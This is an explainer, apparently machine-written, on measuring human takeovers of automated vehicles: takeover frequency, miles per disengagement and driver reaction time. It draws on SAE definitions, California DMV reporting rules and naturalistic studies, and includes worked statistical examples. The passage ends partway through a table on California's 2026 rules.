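# Takeover frequency, miles per disengagement and driver reaction time as measures of human response to automated driving failures

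## The three measures and what happens in a takeover

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates, brakes and monitors the road in place of a driver, usually only on certain roads and in certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. When the system fails or reaches the edge of that domain, a person in the car may have to resume control, which is called a takeover. Manufacturers, regulators and researchers use three numbers to describe takeovers. Takeover frequency is how often people take over. Miles per disengagement is how far vehicles drive between times the automated mode switches off. Takeover time, which many writers loosely call reaction time, is how long the driver takes to respond.

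### One takeover from start to finish

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for the field, gives the example of a car driving itself through a freeway traffic jam while the person in the driver's seat watches a video. When the car reaches a crash blocking the lane, the automated feature, which is built for traffic jams, cannot handle the scene. The feature issues a "request to intervene", and the person drives around the wreck. Researchers mostly call this signal a takeover request.

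The takeover request may be a chime, a dashboard message, a seat vibration or some mix of these. A system of this kind keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request and may slow down during that time. The driver notices the alert, stops watching the video, looks up at the road, and puts their hands back on the wheel and their feet back on the pedals. They work out what is happening (a blocked lane, perhaps a gap on the left) and choose between braking and changing lanes. The takeover time ends when they first deliberately turn the wheel or press the brake, though laboratories differ on exactly which movement counts. The driver still has to get past the wreck and return to steady driving. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly they do so.

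The stages overlap in practice, and hands on the wheel are poor evidence that the driver has understood the scene or decided how to steer. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite experiments in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet into position barely changed between traffic situations. They suggest that this movement is close to a reflex.

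The driver has a time budget for all of this, which is the time between the takeover request and the moment when the system can no longer drive or a collision would occur. Experiments often use seven seconds. At 40 miles per hour a car covers about 18 metres a second, or about 125 metres in seven seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier review in which drivers with a seven-second budget took 3.04 seconds on average to respond. If the car has held its speed, a driver with that average response time makes the first input with about 70 metres left to complete the manoeuvre.

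Some takeovers begin without a request. In another of SAE International's examples, a front tyre bursts, and the person in the driver's seat is expected to feel the car pull to one side and respond. A silent failure, which triggers no alert, is worse for the driver. The automation does the wrong thing, such as closing in on the car ahead in a bend, and the driver has to notice. Because there is no request in these cases, researchers time the response from the critical event.

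### Who must watch and who must respond

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for takeovers because they give the driver different responsibilities for watching the road and for responding when the automation can't continue.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds to a failure or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once, with or without an alert |
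| 3 | The system | The person in the driver's seat, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | The system | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop by itself |

The plain-language labels in the September 2026 revision of SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, follow the same division. SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above, but research on takeovers also covers Level 2 cars because their drivers also have to resume control.

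Level 3 is unusual because the person does not have to keep watch but must still respond when needed. SAE International uses a fire alarm to explain the difference between being receptive and monitoring. Someone who gets up when the alarm sounds was receptive to it but had not been monitoring it. A Level 3 system requires only that the person be receptive, while a Level 2 system requires them to monitor and to act without waiting for an alarm.

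An automation level describes the role that a car's design gives a person, regardless of what that person does. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car is still the driver. A car's level is therefore not evidence that its driver will respond when the automation fails, and any claim about whether drivers respond has to be based on measurement.

The people whom these measurements describe fall into three groups, and figures from one group do not carry over to another.

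The owner of a Level 2 car is an ordinary motorist who has to supervise the automation continuously but may switch it off for any reason. SAE International lists among the driver's duties taking back the whole driving task "whenever required or desired". This complicates takeover counts, because they can include takeovers that the driver wanted but did not need to make.

The person in a Level 3 car is a "fallback-ready user". The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, define this as a person in the driver's seat who is able to operate the vehicle and is receptive to takeover requests and evident failures. Unlike California, SAE International also allows a fallback-ready user to sit somewhere else and drive by wireless link. The user may have been reading for half an hour before the request comes.

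The test driver is an employee who supervises a vehicle still under development. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires someone who monitors the driving environment, supervises the system and can take over immediately at any time. The test driver of a Level 4 prototype therefore has to watch as closely as the owner of a Level 2 car should, although the finished vehicle would not need watching. Test drivers are also trained. *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), from the industry consortium AVSC, sets out a programme that runs from selection and basic driver training through supervised work with the system to periodic re-evaluation. Since July 2026 there has also been a skills examination under SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). Training does not guarantee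 attention, however, and according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the backup driver of an Uber test car was watching a television programme on a phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018.

The manufacturers' drivers took over faster on average than the study participants. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from one set of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. The average across the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled is 2.72 seconds. Training does not explain the whole difference, because the manufacturers' drivers were in real cars and had the job of watching the road, whereas nearly all the studies used simulators and many gave participants something else to do.

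### The three measures and responsiveness

Each measure fits on one line:

- Takeover frequency = number of takeovers ÷ exposure (miles, hours or trips)
- Miles per disengagement = miles driven in automated mode ÷ number of counted disengagements
- Takeover time = moment of the first deliberate steering or braking input − moment of the takeover request (or of the critical event, if there was no request)

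Miles per disengagement includes only the disengagements that the reporting rule counts, so it is not simply the inverse of takeover frequency. If a car covers 3,000 miles in automated mode and its driver takes over 12 times, the takeover frequency is 4 per 1,000 miles. If the reporting rule counts only 3 of those takeovers, miles per disengagement is 1,000. It would be 250 if all 12 were counted.

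Takeover time is one of several reaction times that researchers measure in the same takeover. Zhang and colleagues list three others: how soon the driver's gaze moves, how soon the eyes reach the road and how soon the hands reach the wheel. Authors use the terms inconsistently. Liang and colleagues found that what one paper called "takeover time", another called "takeover reaction time". A published reaction time is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which response was timed.

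What most people want to learn from these numbers is something else again, which might be called responsiveness: the chance that a person responds adequately within the time available. As a formula:

- Responsiveness = probability that takeover time is within the time budget and takeover quality is adequate

An average takeover time does not give this probability. If ten drivers have a budget of seven seconds, and nine respond in 2.5 seconds and one in 9 seconds, their mean is 3.15 seconds. That is less than half the budget, but one driver in ten is too late. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a minority of drivers needing much longer than the average, and warn against setting time budgets by the mean for that reason. An average can also leave out the drivers who matter most, those who never respond, because they have no takeover time.

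### What goes into a takeover rate

Takeover frequency and miles per disengagement are further still from responsiveness, because three things go into them and only one concerns the person. A simple model separates them:

- Takeovers per mile = (situations per mile that the system cannot handle × share of them in which the person takes over) + takeovers per mile that were not needed

The number of situations the system cannot handle depends partly on the system and partly on the route. Early prototypes need more frequent intervention than mature vehicles, and according to Gardner Web, SAE International asks for different skills in the test drivers of each for this reason. SAE also gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines. It can handle a short stretch of faded paint but issues a takeover request on a longer one. The same car with the same software and the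 same driver will therefore produce more takeovers on a badly maintained road.

The rest is the person's willingness to intervene, which can make the figure look better when the driver is less attentive. For example, two drivers might have identical cars on identical roads, where the system meets one situation per 1,000 miles that it can't handle. The cautious driver catches every one of these and also takes over needlessly 4 times per 1,000 miles, for a total of one takeover every 200 miles. The inattentive driver catches only half of them and takes over needlessly once every 2,000 miles, for a total of one takeover every 1,000 miles. If every takeover counts as a disengagement, the inattentive driver's record looks five times better, despite a missed dangerous situation every 2,000 miles. Missed situations aren't counted as disengagements. They may lead to collisions, or the car may get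 through by luck.

Takeover time is the only one of the three measures that times a person, but it reflects both the ability to take over and the motivation to do it, which Zhang and colleagues treat separately. At one extreme of the experiments they collected, participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. At the other, a countdown gave participants 60 seconds' notice, and they took 19.8 seconds. The second group took longer because they had more time, not because their reflexes were slow, so a takeover time means little unless the time budget is also reported.

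### The decisions that rest on each measure

California requires manufacturers to report test miles and failures when they apply for deployment permits. A manufacturer tests first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. At each phase, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters, it must complete 50,000 miles with light-duty vehicles or 500,000 with heavy-duty ones. The deployment application for a Level 3 feature must include the test miles, the past year's collision reports, braking events and a report of system failures as the state defines them. For Levels 4 and 5, the list replaces system failures with incidents in which a vehicle became immobilised. The change makes sense, as the design at those levels doesn't rely on anyone to take over. The list of operational data sets no minimum for miles per disengagement, so a high advertised figure doesn't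 show that a company has passed a test.

Takeover frequency is more useful to a development team than to outsiders, because the team can control many of the other factors that affect it. If the same test drivers follow the same instructions on the same route, a drop in takeovers from one software version to the next is probably due to the software. That inference doesn't hold between companies, because their roads and instructions to drivers differ.

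Designers of the interface between car and driver can use takeover time to decide what form the takeover request should take and how early it should come. Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times with a sound or a vibration than with a visual signal alone or no request. Liang and colleagues propose a time budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They caution against making it needlessly long, because a driver who gets a request well before there is anything to see may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

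## Counting takeovers and calculating the rate

The events and the exposure that go into a takeover rate both depend on choices that a reader of the final figure cannot see. Anyone who has to produce one should work in this order:

1. Write the event definition.
2. Log every deactivation of the automated mode, including those that will not count.
3. Classify each deactivation.
4. Choose the exposure: miles, hours, trips or activations.
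5. Divide the events by the exposure.
6. State the uncertainty.

### Defining and logging the event

The definition of a takeover should be exact enough for a computer to apply, as it is in *ADAS-TO*. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected takeovers from privately driven cars with a windscreen device that runs openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program. The device either drives the car or records while the manufacturer's system drives. The researchers count a takeover when the automation has been on for at least one second without a break and then stays off for at least one second. Their software ignores on-off changes shorter than half a second, which could otherwise turn one takeover into several.

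Any such rule leaves cases out. This count omits a driver who brakes and has the automation back on within a second. It also omits a driver who switches off one of two systems running together, because the software registers a takeover only when both are off. If a takeover means resuming steering, braking or both, that driver may well have taken over, so a careful log records steering and speed control separately. The accelerator also needs a rule, because pressing it ends the automated mode in some cars and only overrides it in others (Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*). Their study uses a later and larger version of the same dataset.

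The log should record both the time of the driver's first input and the time the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the automation was still on. But the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and 61.7% of the clips in the earlier version have one reading every 0.1 seconds. With readings that far apart, it is often impossible to tell which came first, so these logs are a poor basis for deciding who initiated the takeover.

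A tester without access to the car's internal signals can still keep a good log. For its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring association AAA drove five production Level 2 cars in heavy traffic on Los Angeles highways. The drivers touched a screen to mark each notable event and described it aloud into a microphone. One camera filmed the road and another filmed the instrument cluster, while a switch on the brake pedal recorded whether the driver had braked. AAA also rotated its drivers through the cars, because people differ in how much odd behaviour they tolerate from a car before they step in.

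Reasons typed in afterwards are much less useful. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, examined California's disengagement reports. The state gives companies a blank field for the cause, and companies used only 238 different descriptions for the 8,216 disengagements of 2022. An earlier study summarised in the paper started with 159,840 disengagements but set aside about 147,000 because two companies had entered every human-initiated one as "operator takeover". A fixed list of causes with room for a comment would have kept most of those records usable.

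### Who initiated the takeover, and why

Each event in the log needs separate labels for who initiated it, why, and whether anyone had planned it, because one label does not determine the others.

| Takeover | Initiated by | Reason | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not slow for a stopped lorry and the driver brakes | Human | Necessary | No |
| The driver steers around a cyclist whom the car would have passed safely | Human | Precautionary | No |
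| The driver feels like driving | Human | Routine | No |
| The driver leaves the motorway at the intended exit | Human | Routine | Yes |
| The system loses the lane lines and switches off | System | Necessary | No |
| Engineers disable a sensor and the system switches off | System | Necessary | Yes |

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, separate automatic disengagements, in which the system detects a failure and alerts the driver, from manual ones, in which the driver takes control unprompted. California's form lists the system, the test driver, a remote operator and a passenger as possible initiators. According to Khan and colleagues, test drivers initiated 89% of the disengagements in 2022 and 84% in 2023, often because they were instructed to take over whenever they had any doubt.

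In private cars the split looks similar, with 13.7% of takeovers attributed to the system in Wang and colleagues' data. However, their software assigns that label whenever it finds no steering, brake or accelerator input between 0.2 seconds before the switch-off and 0.5 seconds after it, so it cannot distinguish a driver pressing the cancel button from the system switching itself off. It can also mistake a system switch-off for a driver takeover if the driver grabs the wheel within half a second of it.

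A system can also disengage because of the driver's behavior rather than because the road is too difficult. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Level 2 systems. Some said the automation had switched off because it detected that they weren't paying enough attention, or because they had exceeded a speed limit. These events need a separate code, since they reflect the driver's conduct more than the system's ability to drive.

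The reason for a takeover is harder to label. A takeover is necessary if the car would otherwise have hit something, left its lane or broken a traffic rule. It is precautionary if the driver feared one of these outcomes but the car would have coped, and routine if the driver had another purpose. Nordhoff's interviewees took over because the car was steering towards adjacent traffic, because they distrusted it in bad weather, because a passenger was uncomfortable, or because they enjoy driving.

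Many takeovers in everyday use are for ordinary manoeuvres. Of the 16,446 in Wang and Zhou's dataset, 25% coincided with a turn, 16% with a lane change and 19% with a stop at a light or sign. Only 38% occurred while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. Without the manoeuvre labels, a takeover rate calculated from these data would largely reflect how often drivers turn, change lanes or stop.

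Stops at traffic lights and stop signs are hard to classify. Braking for a red light is ordinary driving, but when the system cannot handle lights, the car would run the light if the driver didn't take over. One analyst could reasonably call this takeover routine and another necessary, and the choice would change the category of nearly a fifth of the events. Analysts can avoid this problem by using a separate code for limits that the owner's manual already states.

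Takeovers during planned tests should be excluded from the rate. In fault injection, engineers cause failures on purpose, so the number of takeovers depends on how many failures they schedule. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), which reviews earlier work on the California reports, lists planned fault injection separately from disengagements that the vehicle or test driver initiated.

Labels are uncertain even with written rules. Wang and colleagues used rules to separate takeovers the driver had planned from those forced by a system limit or an outside risk, then asked four experts to judge 500 clips. The experts agreed with the rules on 84% of the clips, but with only 77.1% of the "forced" labels. For the later version, members of the research team relabelled 325 clips blind and matched the original labels 79.4% of the time. Many of the disputed clips in the first audit showed a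 manoeuvre that might also have been a reaction to traffic, such as a lane change away from a risky car, and researchers cannot determine what the driver intended from pedal and steering logs.

### Simulating what would have happened

Whether a takeover was necessary depends on what the car would have done without it. Developers can estimate this by counterfactual simulation. They load the recorded scene into a simulator at the moment of the takeover, put the driving software back in control and let the scene run on. The simulator also needs models of the other road users, because they may react to the car's new path. Developers classify the takeover as necessary if the simulated car touches something or breaks a traffic rule, and as precautionary if it gets through safely.

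Google used the method for its first California report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Its drivers had taken manual control 69 times for safety reasons, and Fortune (2016) reported that 13 of those takeovers had prevented contact with another object in the simulator. Google's software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13. Dixit and colleagues describe the other 56 takeovers as safety-critical for other reasons, such as the perception of traffic lights or yielding to pedestrians. Counting only simulated contacts therefore gives less than a fifth of the rate from counting all 69.

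The rate of simulated contacts also fell, from about one per 6,800 miles to one per 74,000. Only five occurred in the 370,000 miles Google drove in 2015, according to Fortune. Dixit and colleagues put Google's total at 424,331 miles, which leaves eight contacts in the first 54,000 or so.

Such a simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs. Wang and Zhou studied a simpler task, predicting the gap to the vehicle ahead after a takeover. When they supplied the real movement of the vehicle ahead, their model's median error was 0.35 metres over one second and 1.34 metres over five. When the model had to predict that movement too, the errors were 0.39 and 1.84 metres. So if a simulated car clears a pedestrian by half a metre four seconds after the takeover, that is weak evidence that the driver didn't need to act.

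Khan and colleagues note that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, disregards disengagements where nothing bad would have happened. The rule is defensible, but readers can judge its effect only if Waymo publishes the number of disengagements both before and after it uses simulation to exclude some of them.

Outside researchers rarely have the driving software to rerun, but they can measure how close the car was to trouble when the driver took over. Wang and colleagues use time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) and time headway (the same distance divided by the car's own speed). Only 285 of their 15,659 takeovers, or 1.8%, had a time to collision below 3 seconds or a headway below 0.8 seconds. This is a count of close calls with the vehicle ahead, not of necessary takeovers. A driver who notices a stationary queue early and brakes when the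 time to collision is still eight seconds may have prevented a crash, yet the threshold excludes that takeover.

### Miles, hours, trips or activations

A takeover rate should include only automated miles or hours, because a driver can take over only while the automation is on. In the 47 vehicles studied in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, Level 2 features were on for 7.2 minutes of an average 22.8-minute trip. Dividing takeovers by total trip time would therefore give about a third of the correct rate.

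| Exposure | Useful for | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Automated miles | Comparison with mileage reports and crash rates | Slow traffic puts more time, and often more events, into each mile |
| Automated hours | Estimating how often a driver has to act | Fast roads put more distance into each hour |
| Trips | Describing what an owner experiences | Long trips contain more takeovers |
| Activations | Finding what share of uses ends in a certain kind of takeover | Drivers who often switch on and off add activations |

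Speed alone can change a comparison of rates per mile. AAA's cars averaged about 21 miles per hour, and notable events came every 3.2 miles, or every 9.1 minutes. If events came at the same time interval on a motorway at 60 miles per hour, they would be 9.1 miles apart. The system would travel nearly three times as far between events, even though the hourly rate was the same.

Every activation ends in a deactivation, so the number of deactivations per activation is always one, however good or bad the system is. The informative measure is the share of activations that end in a particular kind of deactivation, such as necessary takeovers per 100 activations.

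### How often drivers take over in Level 2 cars

The largest recent dataset, from Wang and Zhou, cannot be used to calculate takeovers per mile because it contains only 20-second clips around takeovers. It includes 16,446 takeovers from 2,585 drives, or 6.4 per drive, but it omits drives without a takeover, so the average over all drives is probably lower. Wang and Zhou note that estimating absolute takeover probabilities requires continuous records. The drivers are also not representative of owners in general, since many are enthusiasts who volunteered their recordings. In the earlier version of the dataset, ten of the 327 drivers supplied 40.4% of the clips.

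AAA recorded the distance and time driven. Its drivers had to intervene in 85% of notable events, which works out at one intervention every 3.8 miles or 10.7 minutes. The most common event was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in, which happened once every 8.6 miles. Systems that require hands on the wheel had a notable event every 2.3 miles, compared with every 7.2 miles for hands-off systems. The hands-off systems also prompted the driver to put their hands back on the wheel every 5.5 miles. If each of those prompts had counted as a separate event, the hands-off figure would have been about 3.1 miles, and most of the advantage over hands-on systems would have disappeared.

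AAA measured these rates in congestion it sought out, with its own staff driving and the following distance at the closest setting in all but one car. It had the drivers leave the automation on for the whole route. An owner can switch it off before a difficult stretch, which adds a routine takeover but may avoid a necessary one.

Older studies also suggest that frequent takeovers are not necessarily dangerous. American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) describes research on Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system from General Motors, in which drivers made an average of 9.98 control transfers per drive, mostly because they preferred to drive rather than in response to danger. Converting that figure to a rate per mile would require knowing the length of the drives and whether the count includes the times when drivers switched the automation on. In the *Naturalistic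 Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, none of the requests to intervene coincided with a crash or near-crash.

Rates can also change as drivers get used to a car, so a rate measured in the first week may not hold in the eighth. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) followed drivers for six to eight weeks and found that system warnings became more frequent with prolonged use.

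### A worked example

Nuro, which tests automated vehicles in California, had very different results in two successive years. The mileage and disengagement counts below appear in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, an article by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog that cites the state's data.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) defines a disengagement as the safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or other concern. The count covers public-road testing in California and excludes private roads, simulation and commercial deployment. The 2025 reporting year ran from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. The DMV does not intend the reports for comparing companies, so this example compares one company with itself.

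| Year | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,690 to 2,500 |
| 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The intervals rest on the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events turn up when they occur independently at a constant average rate. Under that distribution the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, so a quick 95% interval for the 2025 count is 244 ± 1.96 × √244, or about 213 to 275. The exact limits come from the chi-squared distribution, which any spreadsheet has:

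- Lower limit for a count of n = χ²(0.025; 2n degrees of freedom) ÷ 2
- Upper limit for a count of n = χ²(0.975; 2n + 2 degrees of freedom) ÷ 2

For 244 disengagements, the limits are 214.3 and 276.6, and dividing 157,561 miles by each gives 735 and 570 miles per disengagement. For 103 disengagements, the limits are 84.1 and 124.9, which give about 2,500 and 1,690 miles per disengagement.

The two intervals are far apart. Disengagements per mile were 3.2 times as frequent in 2025 as in 2024, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 4.0, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious test drivers could have caused it, but the rates alone are not enough to separate these causes.

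Consumer Watchdog treated an average as a maximum when it wrote in a headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If disengagements occur at random, once every 646 miles on average, about 34% of the gaps between them (e^(−700/646)) would be longer than 700 miles.

### Takeovers that come in clusters

The calculation treats disengagements as independent, but they often share a cause. A badly mapped junction on a daily route can produce one every morning, and a faulty software release can produce dozens in a week. The average may still be right, but 244 clustered events provide less information than 244 independent ones, so the true interval is wider than the calculated one.

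Dixit and colleagues found that in the early California reports, months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They attribute this to trust, since drivers who have seen the system fail may take over more readily. A month of difficult roads could produce the same pattern. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz supplied the necessary data, and their rates differed so much that part of the correlation may come from the difference between the two companies.

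A common correction uses a dispersion factor. To calculate it, the analyst divides the driving into periods of equal mileage, counts the events in each, and divides the variance of those counts by their mean. Independent events at a constant rate give a factor of about 1. The analyst then multiplies the width of the interval for the count by the square root of the factor. If Nuro's factor in 2025 were 4 (an invented value), the interval would run from about 520 to 860 miles per disengagement instead of 570 to 735.

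When a few drivers account for many of the takeovers, the analyst can treat each driver as the unit, as Wang and Zhou do. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. Their interval, which accounts for repeated takeovers by the same driver, is 75.6% to 80.9%. Treating all 2,031 takeovers as independent would give about 76.7% to 80.3%, which is a third narrower and overstates the precision.

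### No takeovers at all

If no events occur, the average miles per event can't be calculated, but the distance driven still sets an upper limit on the rate. If the true average is M miles per event, the probability of driving D miles without one is e^(−D/M). Setting that probability to 5% gives M = D ÷ 3.0.

If a vehicle covers 50,000 miles without an event, the distance California requires of light-duty vehicles in each testing phase, the data support, at 95% confidence, an average of at least about 16,700 miles per event. Supporting an average of at least 50,000 miles would take about 150,000 miles without an event. A single event in the first 50,000 miles would lower the supported average to about 10,500. These figures assume that events are independent, so they are less reliable if events cluster.

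Zero events without a mileage support nothing. Dixit and colleagues note that Tesla reported no disengagements for 2014–2015 and supplied no other data.

### When the mix of routes changes

A company's overall miles per disengagement can fall even when the figure improves on every type of road. In a hypothetical example, a company improves its miles per disengagement by 25% on both motorways and city streets, but its overall figure falls because it moves most of its testing to city streets, where disengagements are more frequent.

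| Year and road | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, motorways | 80,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Year 1, streets | 20,000 | 40 | 500 |
| **Year 1, total** | **100,000** | **60** | **1,667** |
| Year 2, motorways | 20,000 | 4 | 5,000 |
| Year 2, streets | 80,000 | 128 | 625 |
| **Year 2, total** | **100,000** | **132** | **758** |

Overall miles per disengagement fall by more than half. To remove the effect of the routes, the company can apply the second year's rates to the first year's mileage. The 80,000 motorway miles, at 5,000 miles per disengagement, would produce 16 disengagements, and the 20,000 street miles, at 625, would produce 32. The total is 48 disengagements in 100,000 miles, or one every 2,083 miles, a 25% improvement over the first year's 1,667. The same method works for weather, time of day or type of vehicle, if the log records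 both disengagements and miles for each category.

Shifts of this size may well occur in real data. Khan and colleagues found that streets accounted for about 60% of California disengagements with a listed location in 2022 and 24% in 2023. Different companies reported in the two years and the state added road categories, so the share of testing done on streets may have changed less than that. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, warn that expanding a test area can change the rate, because unfamiliar roads bring new difficulties, and recommend that companies report the area. Their summary of the state's reports gives mileage by company and month but not by road type, so an outsider cannot adjust the rate for the mix of roads.

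## Judging a published figure for miles per disengagement

A company that advertises 20,000 miles per disengagement has made choices that can change the number several times over. Anyone deciding what the figure proves should ask five questions:

- Which definition of a disengagement did the company use, and who applied it?
- On which roads did the cars drive?
- Which software were they running?
- What had the company told its drivers about when to take over?
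- Which miles did the company leave out?

California is the best example of how much the answers matter. From 2014 it required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements, and in April 2026 it replaced those reports with other measures.

### What counted as a disengagement

Under Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, switching off the automated mode counted as a disengagement if it followed a detected fault in the technology. It also counted if, in the rule's wording, safe operation "requires" the test driver to take the controls at once. For a driverless car, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

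The word "requires" gave companies much discretion. If a car drifts towards a parked lorry and the test driver grabs the wheel, someone at the company must judge whether safe operation required the takeover. One company may report every takeover in which the driver felt uneasy, while another may leave out those that look harmless in simulation, as Waymo does. Both can say they followed the rule. A blog post from 2019, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, called disengagements "a messy statistic" for this reason.

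The California DMV reads its old reporting rule more broadly than the rule's wording. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". But the wording covered only failures and safety needs, so a test driver who switched the automation off to go to lunch had nothing to report. If the DMV and the companies could interpret the rule differently, two companies could also have interpreted it differently from each other.

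### Roads and software

A company can raise its miles per disengagement by testing on easier roads, without changing the car. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted in discussing an earlier year's reports that companies on less dynamic roads run into fewer issues than those in busy downtown areas.

Outsiders could not correct for this, because the old reports did not break miles down by type of road.

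An annual figure also averages over every software version the cars ran that year. Suppose a company drives 50,000 miles on an old version, with a disengagement every 500 miles, and then 50,000 miles on a new one, with a disengagement every 2,500. It reports 120 disengagements in 100,000 miles, or one every 833 miles, which describes neither version. The same averaging can hide a faulty release that follows ten good months. Section 227.50 did not require companies to report the software version, so only the company could calculate a separate figure for each one.

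### What test drivers are told to do

A cautious driver can record fewer miles per disengagement than an inattentive one, and a company's instructions can shift the figure for a whole fleet. Telling drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt is sensible with a prototype, but it lowers miles per disengagement.

A company that expects journalists and investors to compare its figure with a rival's has a reason to tell drivers to wait and see whether the car copes. Many of those waits will end well, and each one that does keeps a disengagement out of the count. Waiting is dangerous when the car doesn't cope. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres in a second, roughly the distance it needs to stop under full braking on a dry road. A driver who hesitates for one second may therefore no longer have room to stop.

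California's reports contained nothing about drivers' instructions, so they can't show how often companies apply such pressure. A reader can partly check for it using the collision reports that the state also collects. If miles per disengagement and collisions per automated mile both rise, drivers may be intervening too late. Harder roads could also explain the extra collisions, but they would normally cause more disengagements too.

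### The miles left out

According to the California DMV, the annual reports excluded driving on private roads, in simulation, in commercial deployment and in other states, as well as tests of systems below Level 3.

California's reports exclude deployed vehicles, and with them a company's most mature driving. Once a robotaxi service has its deployment permit, the miles still in the report come from work such as testing new software or a new vehicle, where problems are more likely. The figure may therefore fall or stay flat while the service improves. Out-of-state testing can inflate the figure if a company tests in the hardest conditions elsewhere and does its routine driving in California. According to The Robot Report, Waymo said years ago that the state's reports no longer reflected its testing programme as a whole.

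Driverless test miles also need to be treated separately. With no test driver on board, nobody can take the wheel as a precaution, so these miles tend to produce fewer disengagements for reasons unrelated to the software. For example, a company might have 100 disengagements in a million miles with test drivers and 5 in a million miles without them. The miles with test drivers give 10,000 miles per disengagement, while the combined figure is about 19,000. The difference can be large in practice, because 3.3 million of the 9.1 million test miles were driverless in the earlier year that The Robot Report covered.

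### The 2025 reports

The 2025 reports are the last full annual set under the old rule. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in that period. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* gives the total for the year before, when 20 companies with permits did no public road testing. A change in the industry average may therefore reflect only which companies were driving.

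Consumer Watchdog published the figures for three companies:

| Company | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These three account for about 4.7 million miles, roughly half of the state's total. Other companies drove some of the rest, and some may come from driverless tests.

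Zoox's figure in the table is three times Waymo's, but this doesn't establish that its system is three times as good. If disengagements are independent, the gap is too wide to be chance, but it depends on very few events. If Zoox had reported 43 more disengagements over the year, or one more for every 28,000 miles its fleet drove, its figure would have fallen to Waymo's. A slightly more cautious instruction to drivers, or a slightly stricter reading of "requires", could produce that many. Waymo would have matched Zoox if it had classified 119 of its 174 disengagements as unnecessary.

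Nuro's figure is harder to explain away. Nuro would have had to report 8 disengagements instead of 244 to match Waymo's rate. Differences in counting could account for part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Harder routes or more cautious drivers might also account for some of it, as they might for the decline in Nuro's own figure since 2024.

The California DMV says the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog used them to compare companies anyway, and cited the result in arguing against Uber's plan to deploy robotaxis with Nuro's technology. The figures support the narrower conclusion that Nuro's test drivers were still taking over often in 2025 and that the company should explain why.

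### The rules adopted on 28 April 2026

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement. Companies no longer report disengagements. Besides collisions and police notices of traffic violations, they now report four things:

| Measure | What companies report | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a person took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably | Companies testing with a driver, monthly; makers of deployed Level 3 vehicles, quarterly |
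| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless vehicle got stuck in traffic | Companies testing without a driver, monthly; makers of deployed Level 4 and 5 vehicles, quarterly |
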